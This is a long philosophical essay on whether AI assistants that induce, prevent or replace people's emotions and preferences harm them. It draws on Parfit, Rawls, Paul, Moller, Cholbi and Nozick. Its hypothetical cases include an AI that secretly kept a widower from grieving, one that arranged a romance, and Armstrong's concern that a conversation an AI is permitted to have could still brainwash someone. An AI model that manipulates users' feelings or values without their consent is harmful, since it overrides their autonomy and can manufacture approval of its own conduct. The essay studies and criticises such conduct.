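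A critic of the pill could also stop using satisfaction to measure how good a life is. On what Parfit calls an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them, and others, such as being deceived, are bad for them. A critic can easily use this theory to object to a life of sermons and television. It is harder to use against a pill that replaces Sam with an equally loving spouse and philosophy with astronomy, because the new life could contain every kind of good on the list that the old one did, and most people would still refuse the pill.

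### Bare persons and created desires

The political philosopher John Rawls offered an explanation of what is missing when he discussed a formula for comparing how well off people are, w = u(x, y). Here w is a person's well-being, x is her circumstances, such as her property and liberties, and y is the person herself, including her abilities, desires and final aims. If people all agreed on this scale and lived by it, they would try to raise w by changing y as readily as x. These "bare persons", as Rawls called them, would give up any conviction or loyalty for a higher score, so they would have no way of life that was distinctively theirs. Arneson's pill works mainly by changing y.

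Rawls was writing about justice between citizens. His objection applies to people who are attached to Sam, or to philosophy, and not merely to the satisfaction they get from them. It need not apply to someone who cares more about his overall satisfaction than about his spouse, and for him the pill is a good offer. Some attachments also don't deserve protection. Arneson's article opens with Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, whose passion for Catherine wrecks several lives, including his own, and still controls him long after her death. A friend might well wish Heathcliff could be rid of it.

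Michael St. Jules builds a theory of welfare on this thought. He denies that creating a desire and then satisfying it can simply make up for abandoning one that a person already had. He models his theory on a position in population ethics that it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new happy people. A preference-affecting view applies the same rule to the desires within a single life, so that satisfying existing preferences is good but creating satisfied ones is neutral. In the numerical example, the 3,200 points from the pill therefore don't count. St. Jules adds that if Arneson declines the pill, he never has the desires that would have made him approve of taking it, so he has neglected nothing that he will ever care about.

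How much this protects anyone depends on which desires count:

- If only present desires count, we would have to ignore changes that are coming anyway. A father who knew that his fifteen-year-old would soon outgrow a band would still have to pay for the tattoo.
- If the desires that count are those a person would have if we did nothing, we would have no reason to warn a man who is about to swallow Arneson's pill in the belief that it is a sweet. Left alone, he will soon be in favour of having taken it.
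- If the desires that count are those he will actually have, either choice can vindicate itself. With the pill his desires favour the pill, and without it they favour Sam.

St. Jules rejects counting only the desires people have now. He prefers to start from the desires people will actually have, and he concedes that some views of this kind permit replacement. Another option is to count new satisfactions only if the gain outweighs the damage to the person's old attachments or identity. St. Jules thinks even this imposes too much on people. His own position has a drawback, since he expects it to give less priority to preventing human extinction.

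One defence of the pill is that people often misjudge their own good, so Arneson's reluctance may be a mistake like any other. St. Jules answers that ordinary mistakes are different. A man who avoids the dentist will mind the toothache when it comes, whereas Arneson would mind missing his television programmes only if he had taken the pill.

Another reply grants that the pill would benefit him but holds that slipping it into his drink would still be wrong. A rule against manipulating people would then be enough, without a new theory of welfare. This is close to ordinary morality and fits well with Heathwood's position. But suppose a bystander sees that a stranger is about to drug him, or that he has picked up the wrong glass. A rule that only forbids her to drug people gives her no reason to step in, and if the pill is good for him, concern for his welfare is a reason to let him drink. She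 could point out that changing people without their consent usually turns out badly and destroys trust. That supports a policy against such changes in practice, but it doesn't explain why the change still looks bad for him when the story guarantees that it turns out well.

Arneson writes that if a friend had swallowed the pill by mistake, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad, for the friend's sake". This verdict would make sense if the two lives were too different to compare. It would also mean that nobody had a reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the mistake. Anyone who would prevent it has to reject the verdict or find a reason that does not concern the friend's welfare.

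The hardest objection for St. Jules is that replacing desires sometimes seems plainly good. Children acquire new interests, and people are often better off for not having married the first person they fell in love with. St. Jules explains the children's case by what they already have. They care, or will come to care, about having friends and not being bored, and a child may be disposed to enjoy chess before she has seen a board. This explanation is persuasive for chess but helps less with Dov, because his behaviour, like that of the woman with the heroin, does not show whether the AI found a dormant liking or created a new one.

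### Approval after the change

People who change others to benefit them often expect thanks later, and they take the thanks as proof that the change was good. Parfit has a short argument against this. He stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party and never regrets it, but he wouldn't have regretted going to the party either. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible.

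Parfit's solution is to compare how glad he would have been about each choice. If he would have been only mildly glad about the party and is very glad about *King Lear*, then reading was better. This comparison is sensible for ordinary evenings, but it is much less safe with an AI whose objective is lasting contentment, because such an AI tries to increase the strength of a person's gladness, which is what the comparison relies on.

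The same problem arises for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Their defenders often say that a good nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this criterion ambiguous. Some people already know what they want, and the nudge helps them get it, as a signpost does. Others have a self-control problem that the nudge helps them overcome. In both cases, the result can be checked against what the person wanted before the nudge. That check isn't available for people who would be content with either of two outcomes, or whose later preferences the nudge produced.

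A patient named Thomas belongs to this last group. He will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor steers him, so any nudge that changes his decision passes the test. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a reply by the economist Robert Sugden, who thinks it is a mistake to say that the nudge changes Thomas's preferences. The doctor directs Thomas's attention to the benefits of the operation, and Sugden doubts that people have hidden preferences that are independent of such influences. On this view, Thomas is like the Americans whose answers about communist journalists depended on the order of the questions, and his later happiness doesn't show that the doctor found out what he really wanted.

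Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the criterion is indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people may be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that a direct appeal to welfare might settle such cases, although it may be impossible to compare the two lives. In the case of Arneson's pill, that appeal would first require deciding whether satisfying desires the pill created counts toward a person's welfare.

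Relying on approval is also circular when someone has engineered the change. Arneson's approval of the pill comes from desires the pill gave him. If we use his approval to decide whether the pill served him well, we assume that those desires are fit to judge it, which is part of what we want to know. If he later took a second pill that restored his old desires, he would go back to Sam and call the first pill a terrible mistake, so his verdict depends on which pill he took last.

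Even sincere approval is evidence of a good change only to the extent that the person would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that half of all changes in people's tastes serve them well, by whatever standard one prefers, and that 90% of people approve of the good changes and 30% approve of the bad ones. A change that someone approves of then has a 75% chance of being good. If an AI instead arranges the changes to make people content, so that 99% approve of the good ones and 90% approve of the bad ones, approval raises the chance only from 50% to about 52%. These figures are invented, but approval is weak evidence whenever a process produces it almost regardless of merit.

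### Consent before the change

If approval comes too late, perhaps the AI should ask first, but the person may not be able to answer. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives the best-known reason for this doubt in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), which supposes that you have one chance to turn into a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they would never go back. They can't explain what is so good about it, because you have to be a vampire to know. Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely on their testimony alone, since their preferences are now those of vampires, not humans.

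The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways a transformative experience can change someone. It changes her epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It changes her personally if it alters such things as her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time is an example of both.

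In a talk for the website Edge, Paul separates the two with a choice of breakfast in Thailand. You can have pineapple, which you know and like, or durian, which some people love and others find repulsive. People usually decide by imagining each option, giving it a value and choosing the higher one. You have never tried durian, so you can't give its taste a value and have no preference based on taste. Little depends on the choice, so you might as well toss a coin. A coin toss is less attractive when a man who was born deaf and has built much of his life around the Deaf community is considering a cochlear implant, or when someone is deciding whether to have a first child. They lack the same kind of information, and the outcome may also change what they care about.

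They can still consult statistics on how other people have fared. Paul accepts that such evidence helps, but she thinks deciding by it alone would leave out what the person most wants to know, which is what the new life would be like for them. She proposes choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. Bykvist (2015), reviewing her book *Transformative Experience*, stresses that this is demanding, because the choice is rational only if the discovery has value for the person whether the experience turns out well or badly.

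Paul's subject is rational choice, and in the talk she sets moral questions aside. Concluding from her argument that nobody can consent to a transformative experience goes too far. People validly agree to operations and decide to have children without knowing what either will be like. They can understand that they are taking a gamble, and roughly how large it is, and still accept it.

The three cases differ in how much is hidden from the person asked to consent. Dov's case is close to the durian example, since he could have agreed to eight months of free jazz out of curiosity and lost little if he hated it. If Ines has been in love before, she knows a good deal about what she would be agreeing to, though not what it would be like to love Piet. Henrik's case is odder because the AI would be asking him to agree to miss an experience. He may have grieved for his parents, but he has never lost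 a wife, and if he says yes, he won't find out what he gave up.

Even perfect foresight would not settle which preferences should count. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether someone who can see that a decision will change her preferences should still decide by her present ones alone. If Arneson knew every detail of his future with the television, his refusal would still express only what he wants now. A defender of the pill could object that honouring his refusal favours the earlier man merely because he comes first. The reply is that the later man will exist only if somebody goes ahead with the pill, whereas the earlier man exists either way.

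Consent is most convincing when a person has chosen the change herself and has a reason for it. Robert Noggle's *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work and wants to want to work. Wishing for the motivation doesn't produce it, so he undergoes conditioning, which succeeds. Noggle expects most people to regard the new desire as authentic, even though some theories of autonomy give great weight to a preference's history. Hansel knows what it is to feel like working and how the conditioning will bring that about, and he had his reason for wanting it before the conditioning began. Dov's case would look much the same if he had asked for the music before his morning coffee because he was tired of leaving the room when his friends put it on.

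### A ten-minute conversation

An AI can hardly ask for this kind of consent every time it speaks, so the practical alternative is a general permission. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, explains why that is dangerous. Hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a person they disagree with, but most people object to brainwashing someone into an obedient follower who will betray all his former ideals. The two have always been easy to tell apart because no human can brainwash most people in ten minutes. Armstrong suggests that an AI may well be able to. People have fallen in love in less time, he notes, and nobody knows how hard it is to cause this on purpose.

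The conversation would pass every check that relies on what people say or do, because people accept such conversations, call them harmless, and few have a meta-preference against them. But they allow these conversations because they know roughly what ten minutes of talk can do. A skilled enough speaker could stay within what people allowed while removing their reason for allowing it. Armstrong expects it to be hard to work out how much of people's approval depends on what they expect the consequences to be.

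Nobody has shown that a conversation can replace someone's goals in this way. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot shifted people's ratings of particular acts, which is very different from replacing their goals. But the participants had likewise agreed to a conversation and not to the change it produced.

A narrower permission that excluded any conversation that changes a person's values would rule out too much, because people's values also change when a friend gives them a good argument or tells them about her illness, and few would want protection from that. The AI could instead predict the effect and disclose it, for example by telling Ines that if she goes climbing on Thursdays, she will probably be in love with a vet by the summer. This would give her something definite to accept or refuse, but she still couldn't know what that love would be like, and the AI could make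 her more likely to agree by asking on an evening when she was rested and cheerful.

### Where the answers still count

A refusal is the most informative answer a person can give beforehand. It shows that the change goes against something she wants now, and if the AI has not yet begun to influence her, it did not cause the refusal. She may be wrong about what is good for her, like the man avoiding the dentist. But then the AI should be able to name something she has overlooked that she already cares about, or will care about whether or not it changes her. The prediction that she will be glad once it has changed her is not such a reason.

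Consent given beforehand is limited evidence, and its strength depends on what the person agreed to. Hansel agreed to a specific desire, method and reason. Someone who agrees to "anything that makes me happy" specifies none of these, and her agreement would cover Arneson's pill. If the experience is truly new to her, her consent shows at most that she accepted the gamble. It can answer the complaint that nobody asked her, but it doesn't show that the change was good for her.

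Approval afterwards is weak evidence that a change was good if the AI produced that approval, but disapproval is still useful evidence that the change was bad. Suppose 1% of people disapprove of a good change and 10% disapprove of a bad one. If good and bad changes are equally common, a complaint means there is about a 91% chance that the change was bad. An AI that is good at making people content therefore has more reason to listen to the few who are not. It would be a serious mistake for it to treat their complaints as a sign that they need more soothing.

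Later approval also carries more weight when it rests on standards the intervention did not change. Ines loves Piet, but she can still notice if he lies to her or if she has stopped seeing her sister, and judge this by what she expected of a partner before she met him. Dov can tell whether the concerts are ruining him. Henrik's case is the hardest to judge, because the AI removed the grief that might have made him question his good year. If he once told Ruth that he would want to mourn her properly, that is better evidence of what he wanted than anything he says about the year now.

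## Preventing an emotion

Henrik never felt the grief, so he can't miss it, and that makes it hard to say what his assistant took from him. A cruder intervention is easier to judge. Armstrong imagines an AI that knows people prefer to avoid pain, sees that meaningful contact with others is sometimes painful, and so ends all such contact. He answers that people have many other preferences, and that most people plainly don't want total loneliness. If this is clear to us, he argues, it would also be clear to a very intelligent AI.

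A commenter objected that Armstrong's scheme puts the intelligence in the wrong place. A separate procedure works out what people prefer and combines the results into a score, which the AI then tries to maximise. If the procedure gives too little weight to loneliness, a cleverer AI will only isolate people more efficiently. Armstrong replied that his claim was conditional on the procedure defining people's preferences well. If it does, an AI that can only approximate its result will still avoid the failures that any human would recognise. He agreed that more research is needed on whether it does.

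Even if he is right about loneliness, his argument hardly applies to Henrik, because it covers only failures that are obvious to everyone. Henrik still has his friends and his memories of Ruth, and most people who met him would think he was coping admirably. To show that anything was wrong with his year, we have to explain what is good about a painful emotion.

### Painful but fitting

People who call an emotion appropriate may mean that it is morally proper or that it is fitting, which means it presents its object accurately. As Yao explains, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that these are separate questions. Envy is fitting when a rival has something good that one lacks. The woman who envied her brother's house may have been wrong to envy him, but if the house really was better than her flat, her envy was accurate. D'Arms and Jacobson gave the name "moralistic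 fallacy" to the mistake of concluding that an emotion is inaccurate because it is wrong to feel it.

Whether an emotion is fitting also depends on how strong it is. For most people, mild worry about a wasp is fitting and terror is not, although both involve seeing the wasp as something that could hurt them.

Grief can ruin a man's sleep, damage his health and still be correct. To grieve is to see a death as the loss of someone precious, and Ruth's death was such a loss. If grief fits her death, then the AI prevented an accurate response when it kept Henrik from grieving. But it doesn't follow that Henrik ought to grieve. A surgeon who pitied each patient in proportion to the patient's suffering might be unable to operate, and nobody would blame her for suppressing her pity until the evening. It would take a further argument to show that preventing Henrik's grief is bad for him or contrary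 to what he wants.

### What quick recovery costs

The philosopher Dan Moller makes such an argument in *Love and Death* (2007), although he is writing about people who recover quickly without help from a machine. He begins with research on people who have lost a husband or wife. In one study, nearly half did not show even mild depression. In another, the widowed participants had significantly more symptoms of depression than a comparison group two months after the death, but not later. About one in ten feel markedly better than before. Others never recover, and a surviving spouse's risk of dying rises sharply soon after the loss. Still, most people seem to suffer for a much shorter time than they expect to.

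One could see this as simply good news. That reaction reflects what Moller calls the Adaptive Theory, which holds that the best response to a loss is the one that most promotes the interests of the person who suffered it. By this standard, Henrik's AI has done its job almost perfectly.

Moller thinks people can love their husbands and wives and still recover quickly from their deaths. The sacrifices they make for their spouses, and their suffering when their spouses suffer, are ample evidence that they care. He compares them to young academics who are refused a permanent post they really wanted, but who within months have explained the refusal away and adjusted. He worries instead that the dead mattered less than they supposed. Similarly, a baseball player's importance to his team depends partly on how the team does without him, and if it keeps winning, it needed him less than he thought.

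Moller worries that the survivors lose insight into their own lives. He suggests that emotions are part of how people perceive value, somewhat as eyes are part of how they perceive colour. A widower who can state that his wife is dead, but feels nothing about it, has not fully taken in what has happened. As evidence, Moller cites patients with emotional disorders who do badly at games of chance because bad outcomes no longer strike them as bad, and psychopaths who reason normally but seem unable to grasp why their victims matter. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns people whose emotions are generally impaired, and Henrik's emotions work. He remembers Ruth with affection, which is itself a way of perceiving her value, and it is less certain that someone with ordinary feelings fails to perceive a loss because he misses one episode of grief.

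Moller describes an imaginary species, the Super-resilient, for readers who care little for insight. The Super-resilient would walk through fire for their spouses, but when a spouse drops dead in front of them, they shrug and see what is on television. Most people find this disturbing. If they are right to be disturbed, there must be something regrettable about feeling so little, even if Moller is wrong about what it is.

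An opponent can point to the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour and never remarry. Humans seem to have settled at a sensible point between the two. Moller accepts that this point may be the best one overall, but he thinks it still has drawbacks. He compares it to caring far more about our families than about strangers, which may also be for the best but still leaves a good deal to regret. He does not say that people should grieve longer, and he would not want anyone to live like the Sub-resilient.

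Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Grief and Recovery*, reply that sadness need not last long to teach a person something. A few weeks of intense sorrow may give a widow a deep understanding of her loss, which she may keep after the sorrow fades. They also cite a project that interviewed about 1,500 married people and followed them for nearly ten years. Those who coped well after a spouse's death had had marriages much like everybody else's.

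This is a good reply to Moller, but it doesn't cover Henrik's case. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder expressly set aside the rarer cases in which a surviving spouse does not grieve at all. They suggest that such a person, unlike someone who grieves briefly and intensely, may fail to appreciate the loss. Their reply depends on a few weeks of grief, which Henrik didn't have.

They limit their discussion in another way. In many countries outside the industrial West, people care less about how sad the bereaved are than about whether they perform the mourning rituals that tie them to their community. Neighbours there might think that a widower who performed every ritual but felt little grief had done his duty.

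Smuts (2015), in a paper also called *Love and Death*, thinks Moller has identified a real cost of getting over a death, but that people are dismayed because they will stop caring about the person they loved, even if they remember how much that person once meant. *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, an essay in the online magazine *Psyche*, explains why reassurance about recovery can seem beside the point. Anyone designing a creature that had to live among others would give it some grief, so that it could have friends, but would keep the grief short. According to the essay, the bereaved are thinking about the dead, not looking at themselves as a designer would, so to them the benefits of resilience are "a change of subject". Henrik's AI takes the designer's position all year, with his contentment as its objective, whereas his grief would have been about Ruth.

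### What grief is for

In *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, Cholbi (2018) argues that grief is a long activity made up of many emotions. If it were only a perception of loss, one vivid minute of it might be enough. Sadness, anger, anxiety and even joy keep directing the mourner's attention to the person who has died, often before the mourner understands why. Cholbi quotes Augustine, who hated every place he had shared with a dead friend but took delight in his own tears.

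Cholbi argues that a grieving person attends to the relationship, which death has changed but not ended. A widower can no longer argue with his wife or ask her to forgive him, but he can still keep promises to her, come to see an old quarrel differently, and decide what to do with her piano. Through grief, he works out how to go on being related to her. Because people build so much of their lives around those they love, he also has to ask what he now cares about. Cholbi concludes that the good grief offers is self-knowledge. He gives the example of a doctor who followed a parent into medicine. When the parent dies, she may realise that she was only ever seeking approval, or that medicine was the right choice even so.

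Cholbi therefore agrees with Moller that something can go wrong when grief is missing, but he doesn't measure the loss by how little someone suffers, because a person can suffer a great deal and learn nothing. Others seem to grieve but never attend to the changed relationship. Cholbi expects this especially among people who suppress their feelings through distraction, which is the only method the AI uses. He doesn't think people who do not grieve are in a bad state, only that their lives are less good than they could have been.

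Self-knowledge may be too narrow a purpose for grief. Critics point to ordinary cases in which nobody would expect the griever to learn much about himself, and Cholbi concedes that after a close and open relationship, grief may amount to little more than missing the person. If Henrik and Ruth understood each other well, forty-one years of marriage may have left him with few discoveries to make. On Cholbi's account, he would then lose little by not grieving. Many people would still feel that he had missed something important, perhaps because they think he owed Ruth his sorrow, or that missing her was worthwhile even if it taught him nothing.

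Cholbi also holds that people who fail to grieve well should regret it as something they helped cause, not as a misfortune they merely witnessed. This fits a man who works constantly to avoid thinking about his wife. But Henrik wasn't trying to avoid anything when he answered a friend's call or went to help a neighbour with a fence, so if anyone wasted his chance to grieve, it was the AI.

### Drugs that blunt memory

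The nearest real technology is propranolol, a common heart medicine. It blocks the action of the stress hormones that strong emotion releases, which strengthen memories. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, describes an experiment in which Larry Cahill and colleagues gave half the participants propranolol and half a placebo. An hour later, they showed the participants a series of slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, people in the placebo group who had heard the tragic story remembered the slides in more detail than those who had heard the dull one. People who had taken propranolol before hearing the tragic story did not show this improvement in memory, although they had found the story extremely sad at the time.

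In 2002 Roger Pitman and colleagues tried the drug on patients who had come to an emergency room after a trauma, usually a car accident. Patients took either propranolol or a placebo for ten days, starting within six hours of the trauma. A month later, those on propranolol had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, in which memories of a terrible event keep returning and disrupt the person's life. After three months the two groups had similar symptoms, but the propranolol group still reacted less strongly, in body and mind, when reminded of what had happened. This was a small pilot study, and later researchers have found such effects hard to reproduce.

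The Council was more concerned with what a better drug might do. It imagines a man who witnesses a murder and immediately takes a pill so that the memory won't haunt him. He can still report the facts, but he comes to think the murder "wasn't so terrible". As in Moller's point about insight, his feelings when he recalled the murder would have helped him judge how bad it was, and without them he may misjudge it. The Council adds that other people have a stake in some memories. If every Holocaust survivor had numbed the memory, they might have been happier, but the rest of humanity would have lost something it needed.

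Timing is also a practical problem, because the drug works only if a patient takes it during or soon after the event, before anybody knows who will become ill. Some patients would escape years of suffering, but others would have lived well with the painful memory and perhaps put it to good use. Nobody could ever tell patients which group they had belonged to.

*The normativity of memory modification* (Liao and Sandberg, 2008) is more permissive. It takes the same concerns seriously but leaves the decision to the individual, provided that she doesn't harm others, or herself in certain ways, and has no duty to keep the memory. Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu defend this view more informally in *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*. They point out that ordinary memory is already full of errors, so anyone who insists on truthful memories should be worried even without any drug. They also think it unlikely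 that someone could erase all knowledge of a personal tragedy, since family and friends would still know about it.

Their best example shows how a person can keep every fact about an event and still lose something. A drunk driver hits you, and the hospital dulls the emotion in your memory of the accident. When the driver later asks you to forgive him, you agree easily because you feel no anguish. But forgiving normally means overcoming resentment, and you had none to overcome, so it is doubtful whether you have forgiven him.

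Phillips (2008), in *Preventing Bad Memories*, doubts that suffering deserves this much respect. As a medical student he treated a man with Guillain-Barré disease, a nerve disorder, who was transformed by his ninety days in hospital. Phillips found the transformation amazing but would still have cured the man immediately if he could. His comparison between illness and painful memories is fair for people whose memories are crippling. It is weaker for grief because grief, unlike paralysis, can be an accurate response to what has happened, and removing it may also remove some of the person's grasp of the event.

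None of these writers defends what Henrik's AI did. Liao and Sandberg come closest to permitting it, but they defend the patient's freedom to use the technology himself. That freedom doesn't permit a machine or a doctor to use it on him without asking.

### Wanting to grieve

Whether the AI overrode a preference depends on what Henrik wanted to feel, not on what grief is worth. Some people want to grieve. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder mention the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who returned to most of her daily life soon after her mother died. She found this comforting in some ways, but also suspected that it showed a lack of love. The writer C. S. Lewis felt a kind of shame when he began to recover from his wife's death. In a passage that Moller quotes, Marcel Proust describes the dread of losing the people we love, and the worse dread of one day no longer feeling that loss as pain.

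Three writers whose work was to examine their own feelings can't show how common this wish is. Some of it may also be a wish for approval, since Moller cites a finding that people rate the bereaved as more likeable when they display more grief. But an AI that assumes everyone would rather be spared grief will be wrong about some people. If an AI that aimed only to keep a man content found that he wanted to grieve, it could let him grieve or persuade him not to want to.

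### Three wants that prevention can cross

An AI that prevents an emotion may frustrate a person's wish to feel it, their wish to respond truly to events, or their wish to decide for themselves. These wishes usually go together, but an AI can frustrate one without frustrating the others.

A woman may want to cry at her father's funeral. If her brother puts a sedative in her tea that morning, he prevents this. She may have been crying all week and understand what she has lost, but she also wanted to feel grief at the funeral itself.

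Someone else may dread grief but still want her feelings to respond to what happens in her life. She would object to an AI that kept her calm through a bereavement, and equally to one that kept her calm through the birth of a grandchild. This wish is a meta-preference, and she may hold it without valuing sadness at all. The same wish leads many people to refuse a life of pleasant illusions.

The wish to decide for oneself is separate from the wish for particular feelings or for emotional truth. Suppose a soldier would have accepted propranolol if a medic had offered it, and the medic slips it into his water instead. The soldier gets the feelings he would have chosen, and he may have no great interest in emotional truth, but he can still object that the choice was his to make.

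Suppose a woman who was in a car crash a year ago still can't sit in a parked car without terror. She asks a doctor to help her get rid of it, and he does. She didn't want the terror, and she chose to have it removed. Her response to the world is also more accurate without it, because a parked car is not a mortal danger. Relief of this kind goes against none of the three wants and satisfies at least two of them. Despite its misgivings, the Council expected such drugs to greatly help people with disabling memories or chronic depression, because the drugs could restore the capacity for fitting emotion.

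Easing a disabling emotion at someone's request respects their preferences even when the emotion is fitting, though that case is harder. A father whose daughter has died may grieve no more than her death warrants and still be unable to get up in the morning and feed his son. He asks for something that will let him function, but he also wants to mourn her. A treatment that eases his grief lets him do both. He still feels the loss, understands what he lost, and can stop the treatment when he likes. A doctor who removed the grief altogether would go beyond his request and override his wish to mourn.

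### Henrik's year

We can't tell from Henrik's year of fence-mending and phone calls whether he wanted to grieve, and the AI never tried to find out. If he told Ruth that he would mourn her properly, the AI prevented something he wanted, and his contentment now doesn't change that. If he always dreaded grieving and hoped to be spared it, the AI did not go against his wishes on this point.

More probably, Henrik wanted his feelings to respond to what happened to him. Most people do, judging by how they react to the Super-resilient, and after forty-one years of marriage he had a strong reason to want it here. The AI stopped him from responding to Ruth's death as the loss it was, though it did not change his beliefs or deceive him about her death. A defender could say that his affectionate talk about her is response enough. That might be true if he had come to this affection through sorrow,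 or had turned out not to feel much on his own, but the AI intervened before he could do either.

Nearly everyone wants to decide such personal matters for themselves. If he did too, the AI overrode that wish, and he didn't know there was anything to decide. He might have welcomed each phone call on any day, and only somebody who saw the whole pattern could have objected.

Armstrong's regret measure does not capture the harm to Henrik, just as it did not capture the harm of the drug that only cures its own withdrawal symptoms. Henrik did nothing wrong, since he could not simply have chosen to grieve and the AI was preventing every occasion for grief, so his regret may well be zero. Measuring the harm requires comparing his year with the year he would have had if the AI had left him alone.

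That comparison also weakens the best excuse for what the AI did, which is that it spared him terrible suffering. If the research on bereavement is roughly right, Henrik had a good chance of recovering within a few months anyway. In that case the AI saved him perhaps eight or ten bad weeks, and those weeks were all of his grief. The benefit would be much larger for the minority who are still desperate years later. But on the day of the funeral, the AI couldn't tell which group he belonged to, just as an emergency-room doctor can't tell which crash victims will fall ill. The doctor has only six hours to act, but the AI could have waited until the summer, when it could have judged from his sleep and voice how he was doing, and he could have told it whether he wanted any help.

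## Inducing an emotion

Ines's assistant produced a feeling, whereas Henrik's prevented one. Ines loves Piet and can say what she loves about him, but we can still doubt whether the love is really hers and whether it gives her what she wanted. The first can be true without the second. A woman who falls for a swindler's letters is sincerely in love, and the love is her own, but she doesn't have what she wanted, which was a man who loved her back.

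### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that separates a feeling from what it is about. You float in a tank while electrodes stimulate your brain, so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine can also give you the experience of loving someone and being loved in return. You wouldn't remember plugging in, and everyone else could have a machine too, so nobody outside would need you. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life and expected most people to refuse.

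He was arguing against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If hedonism were true, someone choosing purely for her own good would have no reason to refuse the machine. People who do refuse seem to want more than the feeling of love. They want somebody to love them, and the machine can only make them believe that somebody does.

Most people refuse when asked the question as Nozick put it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year students (about 84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused seemed to reject part of the story, for instance by doubting that the machine would work properly.

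The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were refusing to leave the life they knew, whether or not it was real. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine and could now leave it. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% would stay if the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% would still stay if it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard explained this by status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still uses that explanation against Nozick and adds that people may be averse to risk.

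The prison result proves little, since almost anyone would avoid prison whatever they thought about reality. The Monaco result is more interesting, because only half the students chose a pleasant real life. But De Brigard had only about two dozen students in each group, so the true figure could easily be 35% or 65%. His question also has the opposite bias from Nozick's, because the familiar life is now the one in the machine.

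Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He asked his students to advise a hypothetical stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. This time 54.5% of the students recommended the machine.

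Support for the machine was about 40 points higher than with Nozick's question. The slides for a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019), attribute 12 of those points to removing the familiar option, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing other distractions. A large part of the difference therefore has a cause other than status quo bias, even if choosing for a stranger works partly by weakening the preference for the familiar.

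Rowland noticed that Boris's machine also offers him far more pleasure, so even people who value reality might advise him to give it up. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that he offered no option for saying the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference. A better objection is that even someone who cares very little about reality would choose it if they gave up no happiness by doing so. The test therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

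### Wanting someone in particular

Preferring the life you already have is not necessarily a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith, whose work Weijers discusses in his slides, argued that people who decline to switch are keeping particular things they value, such as their friends and their home. On this view, the students who chose to stay in De Brigard's machine were not irrational, because leaving would have meant giving up everyone they knew.

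Weijers tested this with two groups of Americans recruited online. He offered 140 people a more enjoyable life in a machine that would simulate improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines and could no longer be reached, and 68% of them thought they should accept. Not wanting to leave family and friends was evidently much of the reason people rejected the machine.

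However, 42% would have settled for copies even with their families still outside. For them, the experience of being with the people they love may be enough, or they may at least accept it in place of the real thing if they got enough in return. An AI that assumed everyone wants the real person would be wrong about them.

The machine changes what people believe about the world as well as how they feel, whereas a drug could change only how they feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study in which Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes experience more pleasant but doesn't alter perception. The share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill. Some of them may have found a pill less alarming than a tank, but the result is also consistent with many people being willing to accept an artificial feeling if they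 can keep their actual surroundings and companions.

### Drugs for love

This is roughly what a love drug would offer a couple. In *Love Drugs* (2020), the ethicists Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu defend its use by people who want their existing relationship to last. Suppose two people have been married for fifteen years and still respect each other, but feel little when they are together. They have children and would like to want to stay. Earp and Savulescu think such a couple could reasonably take a drug alongside counselling. One candidate is MDMA, which some American therapists gave to couples before the government banned it in 1985. Use must be voluntary, and a drug should not help keep anyone in an abusive relationship.

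Couples already go on holiday or plan candlelit dinners to feel something, and these methods also work partly through brain chemistry. The drug would serve a meta-preference both partners hold, as conditioning served Hansel's wish to want to work. It would also direct each partner's feelings at someone they chose long before. This argument gives little support to an AI that chooses the partner itself.

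Consent doesn't settle whether induced love is authentic, meaning truly the person's own. In *Parental Love Pills* (2011), the philosopher Matthew Liao considers a parent who does not feel love for her child and takes a pill to induce it. Liao argues that an induced emotion can be authentic when the person has good reasons for it. A mother has such reasons, since the child is hers and needs her love. If she came to love him by making herself notice his good qualities, nobody would call that love fake, even though she produced it on purpose.

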